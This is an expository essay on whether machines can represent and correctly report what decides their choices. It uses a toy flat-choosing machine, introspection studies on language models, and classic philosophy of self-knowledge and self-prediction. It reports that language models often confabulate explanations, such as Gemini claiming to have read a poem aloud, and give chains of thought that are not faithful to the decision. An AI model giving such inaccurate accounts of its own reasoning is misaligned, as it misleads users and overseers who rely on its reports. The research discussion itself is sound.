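# Can artificial systems be self-transparent? How machines represent and report what decides their actions

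## What does it mean for a machine to be self-transparent?

A system is self-transparent if it can represent the factors that decide its behaviour and use that representation to report them correctly. Suppose a woman says she took a flat because it was near her work. She is self-transparent about that choice if nearness did decide it and she says so because she is aware that it did. Whether an artificial system can do the same is partly an engineering question and partly a philosophical one. There is no agreed human standard to apply, because psychologists disagree about how often people know their own reasons.

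The question has become practical with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When users ask these systems why they gave an answer, they nearly always get an explanation, whether or not it is related to what produced the answer. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that people usually learn one another's motives by asking. The same method might work on language models if their explanations were reliable.

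A decision factor is anything that, had it been different, would have changed a system's choice or the likelihood of that choice. It can be a feature of one of the options, a setting inside the machine or a stray word in the user's question. A system may represent some of its decision factors but not others, so self-transparency comes in degrees. A system could also be self-transparent without having conscious experiences.

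Self-transparency is a relation between a system and itself. Most public argument about transparent AI is instead about whether people can see how a system works, which Andrada, Clowes and Smart call reflective transparency. Their paper, *Varieties of Transparency*, contrasts this with transparency-in-use, where people stop noticing a tool as they use it, as they do with a familiar pair of glasses. Both are relations between a system and a person.

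A machine can have self-transparency without reflective transparency, or the reverse. An engineer can open a thermostat and see exactly what turns the heating on, though nothing in the thermostat represents that rule. A machine might also represent its reasons and report them correctly while nobody outside could check. Andrada and colleagues note that even the designers of a neural network may be unsure how it arrives at certain outputs. An observer would have little reason to trust such a network's self-report even if it were correct, which is why experimenters prefer small decisions whose causes they have fixed in advance.

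Philosophers also use "transparent" in two senses that are not meant here. The first describes how a person can answer "do I believe that it is raining?" by considering the weather and not her own mind, an idea behind what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls transparency theories of introspection. The second, used in Metzinger's *Dretske on transparency* (2019), describes conscious representations that a subject does not recognise as representations, because she can attend to their content but not to the vehicle that carries it.

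### A machine that chooses flats

Suppose a machine picks a flat to rent. It scores each flat from 0 to 1 on size, light and quiet. It multiplies each score by an attribute weight, the number that sets how much that attribute counts, and adds up the results. It then picks the flat with the highest total.

| Attribute | Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Added to A | Added to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
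| Size | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Light | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Quiet | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Total | | | | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Flat A wins narrowly. Without size, B would win by 0.36 to 0.09. Without light, A would win by a wider margin, 0.57 to 0.33. So if the machine prints "I chose A for its light", the sentence is fluent but false. The machine did use light, but light counted against A.

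Light is still a decision factor, because B would have won if A's score for light had been under 0.1 instead of 0.2. The report "Light mattered" would therefore be true, though not very informative.

A system might report which inputs mattered, how much each counted, or how it combined them, and it can be right about one of these and wrong about another. A machine that lists size, light and quiet has reported its inputs correctly but has not reported their weights. In a close case, the weights need to be exact. Weights of 0.57, 0.33 and 0.10 look like a good approximation, but they put flat B ahead by 0.615 to 0.609, when the machine actually chose the other flat.

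The process is harder to identify. Some choosers use a shortcut called "take the best", comparing the options on the most important attribute and ignoring the rest. Such a machine would also take flat A, because A is larger, so this one choice can't distinguish it from the adding machine. If A's light is lowered to 0.05, the adding machine gives A only 0.585 and switches to B, while the machine that compares only size stays with A. Light was never a decision factor for that machine, so even listing the inputs correctly requires identifying the process correctly.

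In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants choose between homes to rent or between movies, then asked them separately how they had weighted the attributes and what method they had used to decide. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone adds up weighted attributes. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants did, so the earlier researchers had probably marked some correct self-reports as mistakes.

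### The same choice inside a language model

The flat-chooser keeps its weights under labels in a table, where a reporting routine could look them up. A language model has no such table. It takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its context window is the text it can draw on at any moment, including its own earlier output. The model turns input into output by passing numbers through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes there for a particular input are its activations, which change with every input. Its parameters are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Engineers usually call parameters "weights" too, but they are different from attribute weights like the flat-chooser's.

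Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples, which adjusts the parameters. Plunkett and colleagues used it to put something like the flat-chooser inside two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of purchase to make (Macbeth shops for condos), and drew five attribute weights for each character at random between −100 and +100. A character always prefers the option $o$ with the larger sum

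$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i o_i$$

where $\omega_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the option's value on it. The models trained on 5,000 of these choices and never saw the weights themselves.

Fine-tuning does not copy a preference perfectly, so Plunkett and colleagues used a further set of choices to estimate the weights the models had actually learned, then compared the models' reports with those estimates. Macbeth's preferences were drawn at random, so he was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. A model that merely repeated what most people want from a condo would therefore do badly.

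Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. For example, a model might write that A is darker but size matters more, and then pick A. A chain of thought is faithful if it matches the process that produced the choice. It is not guaranteed to be faithful, though it can look like a direct record of the decision. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* that long chains of reasoning do not always agree with a model's internal decision process.

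An explanation that does not match what produced the action may be a confabulation, a sincere-sounding account made up from what is plausible. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included the claim to have "read the poem aloud several times". The model had no means of reading aloud. A human poet might well have worked that way, and the description most likely came from the many such accounts by humans in the training data.

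### Four conditions on a self-report

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has proposed four conditions that would rule out cases like the elephant poem. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) credits a model with introspective awareness if it can describe some aspect of its internal state in a way that meets all four.

The description must be **accurate**. In the example, "Size counted for 0.6" is true, but "I chose A for its light" is false. Language models' descriptions of themselves are often inaccurate too, for instance when they credit the model with knowledge it lacks or misstate how it did a calculation.

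**Grounding** means that the description depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. If the manufacturer glued a sticker reading "I go mostly by size" to the flat-chooser, the sticker would be accurate. But if an engineer then swapped the weights of size and light, the machine would go mostly by light and the sticker would still read the same. Lindsey gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer-based language model (a transformer is the usual design of such networks) because it learned that phrase in training, without inspecting how it is built.

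The natural test for grounding is to change the state and see whether the report changes, but this can mislead. If an engineer swaps the flat-chooser's weights and also replaces its sticker, the report changes with the weights but still does not depend on them. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, worry that fine-tuning can create the same problem. Training a model to take risks may also give it a stock belief that it is risk-seeking, which would remain even if the risk-seeking disappeared. An engineer can check the flat-chooser by changing the weights and leaving the sticker alone. Such an isolated change is rarely possible in a language model, and Morris and Plunkett conclude that tests of introspection are only as good as the precision of the intervention. Lindsey added the vector for a concept to a model's activations and tested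 whether the model detected it.

**Internality** requires the causal route from state to report to run inside the system, not through its outputs. The flat-chooser could keep a log of its past choices, detect that the larger flat usually wins, and print "I go mostly by size". That report would be accurate, and even grounded in a loose sense, since new weights would eventually produce a new log. But anyone with the log could have written it. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few people would call it introspection if you learned that you were angry by seeing your face in a mirror. Plunkett and colleagues guarded against this kind of inference by never letting a model make choices and report weights in the same context window.

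The internality condition is hard to apply to a chain of thought. A chain of thought is output, so a report that a model simply reads off its own reasoning text fails the condition as Lindsey words it. But the text may also have helped cause the answer, in which case the model is reporting a real factor in its decision. Comșa and Shanahan concede that the line between internal and external is blurry, even for people.

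**Second-order representation.** A first-order representation, such as the flat-chooser's 0.9 for the size of flat A, is about the task or the world. A second-order representation is about a first-order one. Lindsey calls this kind of representation metacognitive, and requires that the system register a fact about itself before or while it reports that fact. He imagines an experimenter who asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating the neurons that push it to say "love". The model correctly answers that it is thinking about love, but the stimulation may have simply made it say the word, without the model registering what it was thinking about.

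A wire from the flat-chooser's table to a display that shows "0.6" is another such case. The display is accurate, grounded and internal, but the machine does not use 0.6 as a fact about how it chooses. Lindsey's remedy is to ask questions that a machine cannot answer just by reading out its raw state. For example, one could ask the flat-chooser whether size outweighed everything else combined. It did, because size put A ahead by 0.30 and light and quiet together put it behind by only 0.27. To find that out, the machine has to compute with its own weights and scores, which a bare display cannot do. Lindsey acknowledges that such evidence is indirect and that he has not shown the second-order representations themselves. He also allows that a system could introspect without reporting anything, as people who can neither speak nor write presumably do. Self-transparency also requires the capacity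 to report.

Self-transparency also concerns only internal states that are decision factors, whereas Lindsey's four conditions apply to any internal state. A model that correctly reports the concept "bread" among its activations could satisfy all four, even if that concept had no influence on anything it decided.

### Privileged access

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people have privileged access to their own mental states if they are in a better position than anyone else to know about them. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hunger. You can tell that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to go by your face, your words or a physiological measurement.

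Researchers disagree about how much of this to require of a machine. On Comșa and Shanahan's "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the state it describes. They accept a case in which Gemini estimated its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, from the text it had just written. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) give a counterexample in which an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the reading when he wakes, and he correctly says that he has a fever. The lightweight definition would count his report as introspective, which seems too generous. Song and colleagues propose instead that introspection must be more reliable than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount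 of computation or less. Aoki and colleagues set a stricter condition on the third party. They say a model has privileged access to a quantity only if the model can reliably recover it because its internal states encode it, and an observer who sees all the model's input and output text cannot.

These definitions give different verdicts on the flat-chooser. An observer who sees it take A over B learns only that

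$$0.5\,w_{\text{size}} > 0.7\,w_{\text{light}} + 0.6\,w_{\text{quiet}}$$

and endlessly many sets of weights satisfy that. A machine that reports 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 from its table is far ahead of him. After several hundred varied choices he can fit the weights closely, and by Aoki and colleagues' standard the machine's privileged access has gone, although nothing inside it has changed. By the standard of Song and colleagues it still has an advantage, because looking up three stored numbers costs much less than fitting them to hundreds of choices. But hand the observer the table and he can look them up just as cheaply, so that advantage goes too. (Song and colleagues would in any case allow an exception for states as low-level as a single stored number.)

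So a machine can lose its privileged access merely because it has become transparent to somebody else. This is a good reason to treat privileged access as evidence of self-transparency rather than as part of its definition. Morris and colleagues used it as evidence in a study of people. They showed observers every choice that another participant had made and paid them for accurately guessing that participant's weights and method. If the observers had done as well as the choosers, inference from behaviour would have been enough to explain the choosers' accuracy, though this would not have shown that the choosers used inference.

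## When does an indicator become a representation of the machine's own decision?

Suppose the flat-chooser compares the same two flats again, except that B is now as large as A. Both score 0.9 on size. B still scores 0.9 on both light and quiet, against A's 0.2 and 0.3. With the weights still at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the machine picks B by 0.90 to 0.63, and size gives neither flat an advantage.

An indicator is a part whose state varies with some other state, and the machine makes no further use of it. The simplest one here is a lamp marked "size", wired to the size sensor, that lights whenever a flat scores above 0.5. It lights for B, so a visitor who sees the machine pick B may well conclude, wrongly, that B won on size. The lamp would light even if someone unplugged the part of the machine that decides.

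An engineer could move the lamp to the decision stage, so that it lights when size adds more than anything else to the winner's total. The lamp would then depend on the weights as well as on the flats. At the normal weights, size adds 0.54 to B's total and the lamp lights. If the engineer cut the weight of size to 0.2, size would add only 0.18, less than the 0.27 from light, and the lamp would go out. The lamp is therefore connected to the decision, but at the normal weights it is still misleading, because size also added 0.54 to A and so gave B no advantage.

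A log adds memory, and its entry for this choice would list six scores and the result. Anyone reading the entry could see the tie on size, but not whether light or quiet counted more in B's favor, since B was better on both. A machine with those two weights swapped would have produced the same entry. If the machine also logged the weighted scores, the entry would contain everything needed to answer that question, but no part of the machine would work out the answer.

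### From a calculation to a self-model

The next addition is a module that does work it out. For each attribute $i$ it computes

$$c_i = w_i\,(b_i - a_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight and $b_i$ and $a_i$ are the scores of the two flats. It gets 0 for size, 0.21 for light and 0.06 for quiet, and correctly names light as the main reason B won. The three numbers add up to 0.27, which is B's margin.

The zero means that size put neither flat ahead. Size is still a decision factor, because A won when B scored only 0.4 on size. The module reports what separated these two flats, not everything that could have changed the choice.

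The module also needs a source for its weights. Suppose it reads a copy stored at the factory, and the owner later starts working nights and swaps the weights of light and quiet in the decision stage.

| Attribute | B's lead in score | Contribution before the swap | Contribution after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Quiet | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Margin | | 0.27 | 0.25 |

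The machine still picks B, but now mainly for quiet. The module still reads its stale copy, gets 0.21 and 0.06 as before, and prints "light". Nobody could detect the error from the choice, which has not changed.

Connecting the module to the live weights would solve this problem, but the module's formula is also a kind of copy, because it assumes that the decision stage adds up weighted scores. If an engineer replaced the adding routine with "take the best", which moves on to the next attribute only when the options tie on the first, the machine would pick B on light alone, but the module would still credit quiet with 0.06.

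A self-model is a representation of the system that the system itself uses. The flat-chooser would have one if it used its stored weights to predict the margin of each choice, then compared the prediction with the margin the decision stage produced. After the owner's swap it would predict 0.27 and get 0.25, so something must be out of date. One more choice is enough to find out what. Say the next flat, C, matches B on size and light but scores only 0.4 on quiet. B beats C by 0.15. The two flats differ only by 0.5 on quiet, so the weight of quiet must be 0.3, and light must then be 0.1 to account for the earlier margin of 0.25. (Neither comparison tests the weight of size, because the flats tie on it.)

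Even this machine's model of itself can be wrong. If the owner had set the weight on light to 0.18 and the weight on quiet to 0.24, B's margin over A would have stayed at 0.27 and the check would have passed, even though quiet would have contributed 0.144 and light only 0.126. A mismatch doesn't show whether the model or the weights are wrong. The machine should update its model if the owner changed the weights on purpose, but restore the weights if a failing memory chip changed them.

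### Being in a state and detecting it

The lamp on the decision stage and the contribution module both produce reports about the machine, but only the module has to compute what it reports. The philosopher Hilary Putnam drew a similar distinction in his 1960 paper *Minds and machines* (reprinted in 1975). He wanted to show that the puzzles of the mind–body problem arise for any computing system that can answer questions about its own structure, and so do not depend on anything special about human experience.

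His example was a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. For each state, a "machine table" specifies what the machine prints, where it moves and which state it enters next. *Dennett's 1969 account of introspective infallibility* (Mandik, 2011) describes how Daniel Dennett took up the idea. A machine is in logical state A if it does what the table specifies for A, whatever physical state it is in. If the table for A includes the instruction to print "I am in state A", the machine needs no evidence or computation to arrive at that sentence. If someone asks how it knows, the only answer is "by being in state A".

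To report "Vacuum tube 312 has failed", the machine has to test the tube, and the test is a series of steps that an engineer can describe and that can go wrong. Putnam likened this report to "I have a fever", and the report "I am in state A" to "I am in pain". If a fault made the printer produce "I am in state A" at the wrong moment, he would call it a "verbal slip" and not a miscomputation. Dennett concluded that such a machine cannot misidentify its logical states, because it never has to identify them.

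Putnam also argued that a machine must be in some states without ascertaining them first. Otherwise, ascertaining any state would take the machine through further states, which it would have to ascertain first, and so on without end.

The argument is sound, but the infallibility it gives the machine matters little here. The machine cannot be wrong about state A because it has nothing separate from state A that could conflict with it. The report "I chose B for its light" is more like the report about the vacuum tube. The machine has to calculate light's contribution from a weight and the difference between two scores, so it can make a mistake.

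Hensel (2008), in *From Weak to Strong Functionalism, and Back*, recounts another of Putnam's examples, about a community of robots. A robot can report directly that it is in state A, but it might learn only by experiment that its flip-flop 105 (a switch that stores one bit) is on whenever it is in that state. Even if being in state A and having the flip-flop on are the same thing, the robot can report the state without knowing about the flip-flop. So a correct self-report requires no knowledge of the hardware. Critics of the robot analogy objected that a robot knows nothing about its states and is merely caused to make the right sounds. Hensel thinks this objection works only against Putnam's simplest model, which reports pain as soon as it detects a certain state. This leaves open what a better robot would need in order to know its own states.

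D. M. Armstrong gave the best-known answer, in the chapter "Introspection" of *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968). He held, against critics such as Sydney Shoemaker, that introspection resembles perception, and described it as "a self-scanning process in the brain". On his account, one mental state causes another, which is a belief about the first. The two states must be distinct, so the belief can be false. For example, a person's fear might cause him to believe that he is angry. A second scanner may scan the first, but in a finite brain the series must end with a scanner that nothing scans. Armstrong adds that this last scanner could still have been scanned, since there could always have been one more.

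The flat-chooser's contribution module is a scanner in this sense, but Putnam's printing instruction is not. Schwitzgebel notes in *Introspection, What?* that accounts in this tradition typically involve one fairly simple detection mechanism, or a family of closely related ones. But Armstrong did not think detecting a state was enough to show awareness of it. He imagined people who, when and only when they are angry, press a button that turns on a red light. They can evidently tell the two conditions apart, but this does not show that they recognise them as being angry and not being angry.

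Armstrong asked for two more abilities. The people must be able to tell angry behaviour from other behaviour, in themselves and in others. They must also connect this ability with the original discrimination, by acting to help or hinder the expression of their anger. Putting their heads in cold water would be enough, if they did it only when angry. Armstrong modelled this on a person who can sort brittle materials from tough ones by touch. To show that he recognises brittleness, this person must not only sort the materials but also handle the brittle ones carefully when he has a reason not to break them.

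A lamp that lit exactly when the amount of light in a flat decided the choice would be the flat-chooser's version of the red light. To meet Armstrong's further demands, the machine would also have to identify the choices in its log that were decided by light, and be able to do something about them. If the owner mentions that he is fitting blackout blinds wherever he lives, for example, the machine should give light less weight and leave its other weights unchanged. Anderson and Perlis set a similar requirement in *The roots of self-awareness*, where they define self-representation partly by how the representation motivates the agent.

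Machines use nearly everything they compute, so the requirement that the machine use its representation has to mean that it uses a representation of how it chooses. Armstrong argued that someone doing a sum in his head has to be aware of the stage he has reached, or he would not know what to do next. Stoljar, in *Armstrong's Just-so story about Consciousness*, replies that the next step only has to depend on the result of the last one. The person need not also be aware of having reached that result, and in mental arithmetic people usually think about the numbers and not about themselves. This seems right, and it applies to the flat-chooser as well. When the adding routine reaches 0.54, that number affects everything that follows, but it doesn't meet the requirement because it is a fact about a flat and not about how the machine chooses.

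### Varying with a state and being about it

In a criticism of Armstrong that Metzinger quotes, Güven Güzeldere doubted that scanning could make anything inside the machine be about how it chooses. A scanner pointed at a representation detects the properties of whatever carries it, such as a pattern of electrical activity, but not what it represents. If a scanner reads 0.6 volts in one of the flat-chooser's memory cells, nothing about the voltage shows that the cell holds a weight, let alone the weight given to size. The machine would need something else to connect the cell with its role.

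Fred Dretske's theory of representation suggests what the connection might be. In a passage from *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995) that Metzinger quotes, Dretske claims that all representational facts are "facts about informational functions". On this view, something represents what it has the function of indicating, and a representation can be false because it can fail to perform that function. An indicator without such a function cannot be false. If a short circuit turns on the flat-chooser's lamp, the lamp still varies with the voltage at its terminals, as before. It is in error only if its function is to show the size of flats.

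The factory copy is meant to match the live weights, so it misrepresents them after the owner's swap. This failure made the module unreliable, but it also shows that the copy represents something.

Still, the capacity to misrepresent is not enough for self-representation. Designers decide what the parts of an artefact are for, so the manufacturer could simply declare that the "size" lamp's job is to show why the machine chose. The lamp would then misrepresent the choice of B, although nothing in the machine had changed. Dretske thought that evolution and learning give the internal states of animals functions that nobody assigned. The self-correcting flat-chooser comes closer to this than the lamp does. When its stored weights fail to predict the margin, the machine registers the failure and acts on it, so the weights can be wrong by a standard that operates inside the machine. An engineer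 put that standard there, which makes no difference to predicting what the machine will do, but whether it disqualifies the standard depends on how much weight one gives to history.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, apply the distinction to language models, pointing out that a state is not about a first-order representation merely because it covaries with it. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of a model's internal state (the overall size of its activation vector) exceeds a threshold. If tampering usually raises the norm, the rule will detect tampering reliably. Its report is true and is caused by the state directly, not by way of the model's output. But the rule does not monitor the state as a state of the model, any more than a smoke alarm monitors its own battery when it responds to smoke. In Singh and colleagues'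 experiments, several open-weight models often reported a strange prompt as tampering, as a rule of this kind might.

They contrast this with reflection, a feature of some programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. An ordinary flat-choosing program would just multiply 0.6 by 0.9. A reflective one could look up that it has a variable called "size weight", that its value is 0.6 and that the scoring routine reads it, and could then print this information or change the value. Such a description connects the number with its role, which Güzeldere's scanner could not do. But the description would be false if a programmer had mistakenly used the "size weight" variable to multiply the scores for light.

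A language model always uses its hidden states, the activations in its inner layers, in the first of these ways. When it classifies a film review as favourable, it computes the answer from them, and nobody counts that as introspection. Singh and colleagues ask whether models also represent their hidden states in the second way, and argue that the accuracy of a model's reports is not enough to answer this question.

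### Is the difference only one of degree?

In a draft called *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1976), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, held that it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs or wants to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, though he advised doing it conservatively. If this standard is right, there may be no point at which an indicator becomes a representation. "It thinks the flat is large" conveys a little about the lamp, while "It thinks it goes mainly by light" is more useful because it conveys much more about the self-correcting machine, including how it will answer questions and when it will revise its weights.

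Much of the evidence favours this view. The flat-chooser's module could cover one attribute, two or all three. The machine could refresh its stored weights every year, every hour or before each choice, so even their staleness is a matter of degree.

But adding indicators does not gradually produce a self-model. Suppose each of a flat's three scores is a multiple of 0.1 from 0 to 1. That gives 1,331 possible flats and 1,771,561 ordered pairs of flats. The manufacturer could build a memory that stores, for each pair, the attribute that contributed most to the choice. Its answers would always match the module's. If the owner then swaps two weights, the module needs only two new numbers for all its answers to be correct again. The memory needs a new entry for every pair whose main reason has changed, and another device would have to calculate those entries because the memory contains nothing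 from which to derive them.

McCarthy's standard can accommodate this, since a person who understood her own preferences would also adjust all her answers at once. Some devices fall in between, such as a table with a few rules for revising it, so the boundary is probably vague. The difference is still large enough to test for, but a test limited to familiar cases will miss it.

### Telling an indicator from a self-model

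The most direct test, also used for grounding, is to swap two weights and show the machine the same flats again. A lamp on the sensor will not change, and neither will the report of a module with a factory copy of the weights. A self-model's report should change to match the new weights, though perhaps only after a few choices.

An experimenter can also follow Lindsey's suggestion and ask a question that a bare display, such as a lamp, could not answer, then run the case to check. One such question is whether the flat-chooser would still have taken B if B had scored 0.4 on size. A machine that can calculate with its weights will correctly answer no. The enormous memory could also answer by looking up the new pair, so the experimenter should ask about weights as well, for example whether B would have won if light had counted for nothing.

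Neither test shows that the machine uses the representation for anything except answering. To test this, the experimenter can corrupt the stored weights and leave the decision stage alone. If the weights only feed a display, the display will be wrong but the machine will otherwise behave as before. If the machine relies on them, it will start making bad predictions about its own margins. It will then repair the stored weights or, if it was designed to defer to them, change how it chooses flats to match. Either reaction is good evidence that the machine uses the stored weights as information about itself.

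Nobody knows whether a language model has such a copy, or where it would be. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend experiments in which a first-order mechanism and a second-order one would lead to different reports. To test for the threshold rule, an experimenter could alter the activations without raising their norm, or raise the norm with an unusual prompt. The rule would miss the first and give a false alarm on the second. If a model got both cases right, that would rule out the threshold rule but not every rule like it, because tampering may leave some other mark that a simple detector could pick up. Failing the test would not prove that a model had no self-model, because it might represent the content of its own states without being able to tell whether they came from the prompt or from an experimenter.

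For these reasons, Singh and colleagues think that behavioural tests eventually need support from evidence about how the network is organised. They would look for a monitoring process separable from the process that does the task, and they consider this realistic because a language model's internal computations, unlike a brain's, can all be observed. Separability alone would be weak evidence, since cutting the wire to a lamp doesn't affect the choice of flat either. Disconnecting the flat-chooser's self-model would also leave its next choice unchanged, but the next time a memory fault changed one of its weights, the machine would keep choosing by the wrong weight instead of correcting it.

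## Can any machine contain a complete account of itself?

The flat-chooser's self-model covers three weights and the rule for combining them. It leaves out most of the machine, including the self-model itself. People commonly give three reasons why no machine could do much better. The first is that a description held inside the machine would have to include itself. The second is that a machine could falsify any prediction of its own behaviour. The third is that self-monitoring would need a monitor for the monitor, and so on without end. These objections have different answers, though people often treat them as one.

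### A program that holds its own text

If the flat-chooser's program contained its own complete text, that text would seem to need a copy of itself inside it, and the copy would need another copy. The solution is to store one piece of text and use it twice, as this instruction does:

> Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

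Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the quoted words, then writes them again inside quotation marks, which reproduces the whole instruction. The quoted part contains only the words that come before it, and following the instruction supplies the rest.

Programmers call a program that does this a quine, a name Douglas Hofstadter coined in 1979 after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Any general-purpose programming language can express one. In the 1940s John von Neumann designed a self-reproducing automaton that also uses its description twice, first as instructions for building the offspring and then as something to copy into it.

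Stephen Kleene had already proved a more general result, the recursion theorem, in 1938. Let $Q$ be any procedure that takes the text of a program and an input $y$. Then there is a program $p$ such that

$$p(y) = Q(p, y)$$

On the left, $p$ is run as a program, and on the right its text is an input to $Q$. To construct $p$, let $s(x)$ be the text of the program "run $x$ on the text $x$ and the input $y$". Let $r$ be the program that computes $Q(s(x), y)$ from $x$ and $y$, and let $p$ be $s(r)$. Running $p$ on $y$ means running $r$ on $r$ and $y$, which gives $Q(s(r), y)$. Since $s(r)$ is $p$, this equals $Q(p, y)$.

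So any computation an engineer wants to run on a program's text, some program can run on its own text. For example, if $Q$ searches a text for the number that multiplies the light score, a flat-chooser built this way could find the 0.3 in its own program. The theorem does not give every program this ability. A language model, for instance, cannot read its parameters directly because they do not appear in its context window.

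Having a program's text is also different from knowing what the program will do. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no single procedure can tell from the text of every program whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. The behaviour of a particular program can still be easy to work out, as it is for the flat-chooser's program, which is a few lines long.

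The contents of the machine's memory are harder to describe than its program, because they change as it runs. Suppose the flat-chooser has 1,000 bits of memory and reserves 100 of them for a description of all 1,000. There are $2^{1000}$ possible memory states but only $2^{100}$ possible descriptions, so each description covers an average of $2^{900}$ states. A bigger reserve would help, but as long as it is smaller than the whole memory, some states will share a description. So although a machine can hold its complete program, no part of it can always hold an exact record of the whole machine's current state.

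### A machine that does the opposite of what it predicts

Now give the flat-chooser its own text and a routine called PREDICT, which takes a program's text and two flats and is supposed to return the flat that the program will choose. Replace the machine's usual rule with this one:

```
1. Obtain this program's full text, T.
2. Run PREDICT on T, flat A and flat B.
3. If PREDICT returns A, take B.
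4. If PREDICT returns B, take A.
```

If PREDICT returns A, the machine takes B, and if PREDICT returns B, the machine takes A. Any answer that PREDICT returns is wrong.

PREDICT might also never return an answer. If it works by simulating the program, then when the simulation reaches line 2, it has to run PREDICT on T. That starts another simulation inside the first, and so on without end, so the program never reaches line 3. A faster computer would start each simulation sooner but still never finish. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) describes the same problem, in which the predictor would have to predict its own prediction to get the answer right.

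A machine that does the opposite of whatever is predicted is easy to build. Ismael's example is a box that flashes red when someone feeds it the prediction "green", and green when the prediction is "red". Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, describes a superintelligent predictor that must press a red or blue button at 11:59 to predict which bulb will light at noon. A simple circuit then lights the other bulb. The predictor will fail even if it knows every physical law and every detail of the circuit.

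In a 1965 paper, the philosopher Michael Scriven described a version without the button. His contrary system has the same information as the predictor, computes the prediction itself and then defies it, much as the contrary flat-chooser does. Scriven concluded that human behaviour has an essential unpredictability. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) reply that he confused the question of whether the available information implies what the system will do with the question of whether a predictor inside the same universe can deduce it and deliver the answer.

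This reply is convincing. Suppose PREDICT returns A by default if it has not finished within a minute. The contrary machine will then take B, and an engineer who reads the program can say so in advance. The machine could even store the correct answer, B, elsewhere in its memory, as long as line 3 does not use it. But it can't return B from PREDICT and still take B.

Rummens and Cuypers express the difficulty as an equation. If the choice depends on the prediction $P$ through some rule $f$, a correct prediction has to satisfy

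$$P = f(P)$$

With two flats there are only four such rules. The machine can take A whatever the prediction, take B whatever the prediction, take the flat it predicted, or take the other one. Only the last has no solution. Rummens and Cuypers think that solvable cases are exceptional, but this seems too strong. With $n$ options, the share of rules that have no solution is $(1-1/n)^n$, which is a quarter for two options and stays below 37% for any number. (This counts every possible rule equally, and real machines may not be spread so evenly.)

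If the machine always takes the flat it predicted, any prediction it makes will be correct. Ismael gives the similar case of an oracle that has to say whether the answer it is about to display is "yes". Either answer would be true, so the oracle is free to choose. The machine's statement "I will take B" is likewise more like a decision than a discovery. Although the prediction is perfectly reliable, it doesn't show what B has that A lacks.

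### Popper and MacKay on self-prediction

Karl Popper raised the problem of self-prediction in 1950, in a two-part article on indeterminism in quantum and classical physics. According to Takács, Popper assumed a predictor that knows all the laws of physics, can do all the relevant calculations, and is a physical part of the system it predicts. He argued that even this predictor could not predict its own future completely.

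Rummens and Cuypers find three arguments in the article. One is that a physical predictor cannot describe its own act of describing, and another is that it cannot contain enough information about itself. The flat-chooser's 100 reserved bits illustrate the second of these.

Popper's other argument relied on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which imply that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. He suggested that a computer could not predict whether it would later be able to answer a question about the consistency of the information it held at that time. Rummens and Cuypers answer that an engineer could build a predictor that responds to every mathematical question with an error message, so its answers to such questions would be easy to predict.

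The contrary flat-chooser is unpredictable to itself and yet entirely determined, so Popper's conclusion that even classical physics is indeterministic doesn't follow. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) goes further and denies that such puzzles have any implications for the predictability of deterministic systems.

Takács defends Popper, objecting that Rummens and Cuypers consider only a predictor separate from the system it predicts, not a system that predicts itself. The objection is fair, but Takács also concludes that a physical agent cannot predict its own future states even in principle, and this holds at most for complete predictions. The ordinary flat-chooser, for example, can add up its totals, print "I will take A" and then take A.

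Donald MacKay, a physicist who moved into brain research, made a related argument in 1960. He granted for the sake of argument that the brain is deterministic, and assumed that a change in belief involves a change in the brain. Suppose a scientist writes, in advance, a complete description of the state of a woman's brain at noon. If she reads it before then and believes it, her brain changes, and the description may no longer be correct. The scientist could allow for this effect, but the accuracy of the corrected description would then depend on her believing it. MacKay concluded that her choice is "logically indeterminate" until she makes it.

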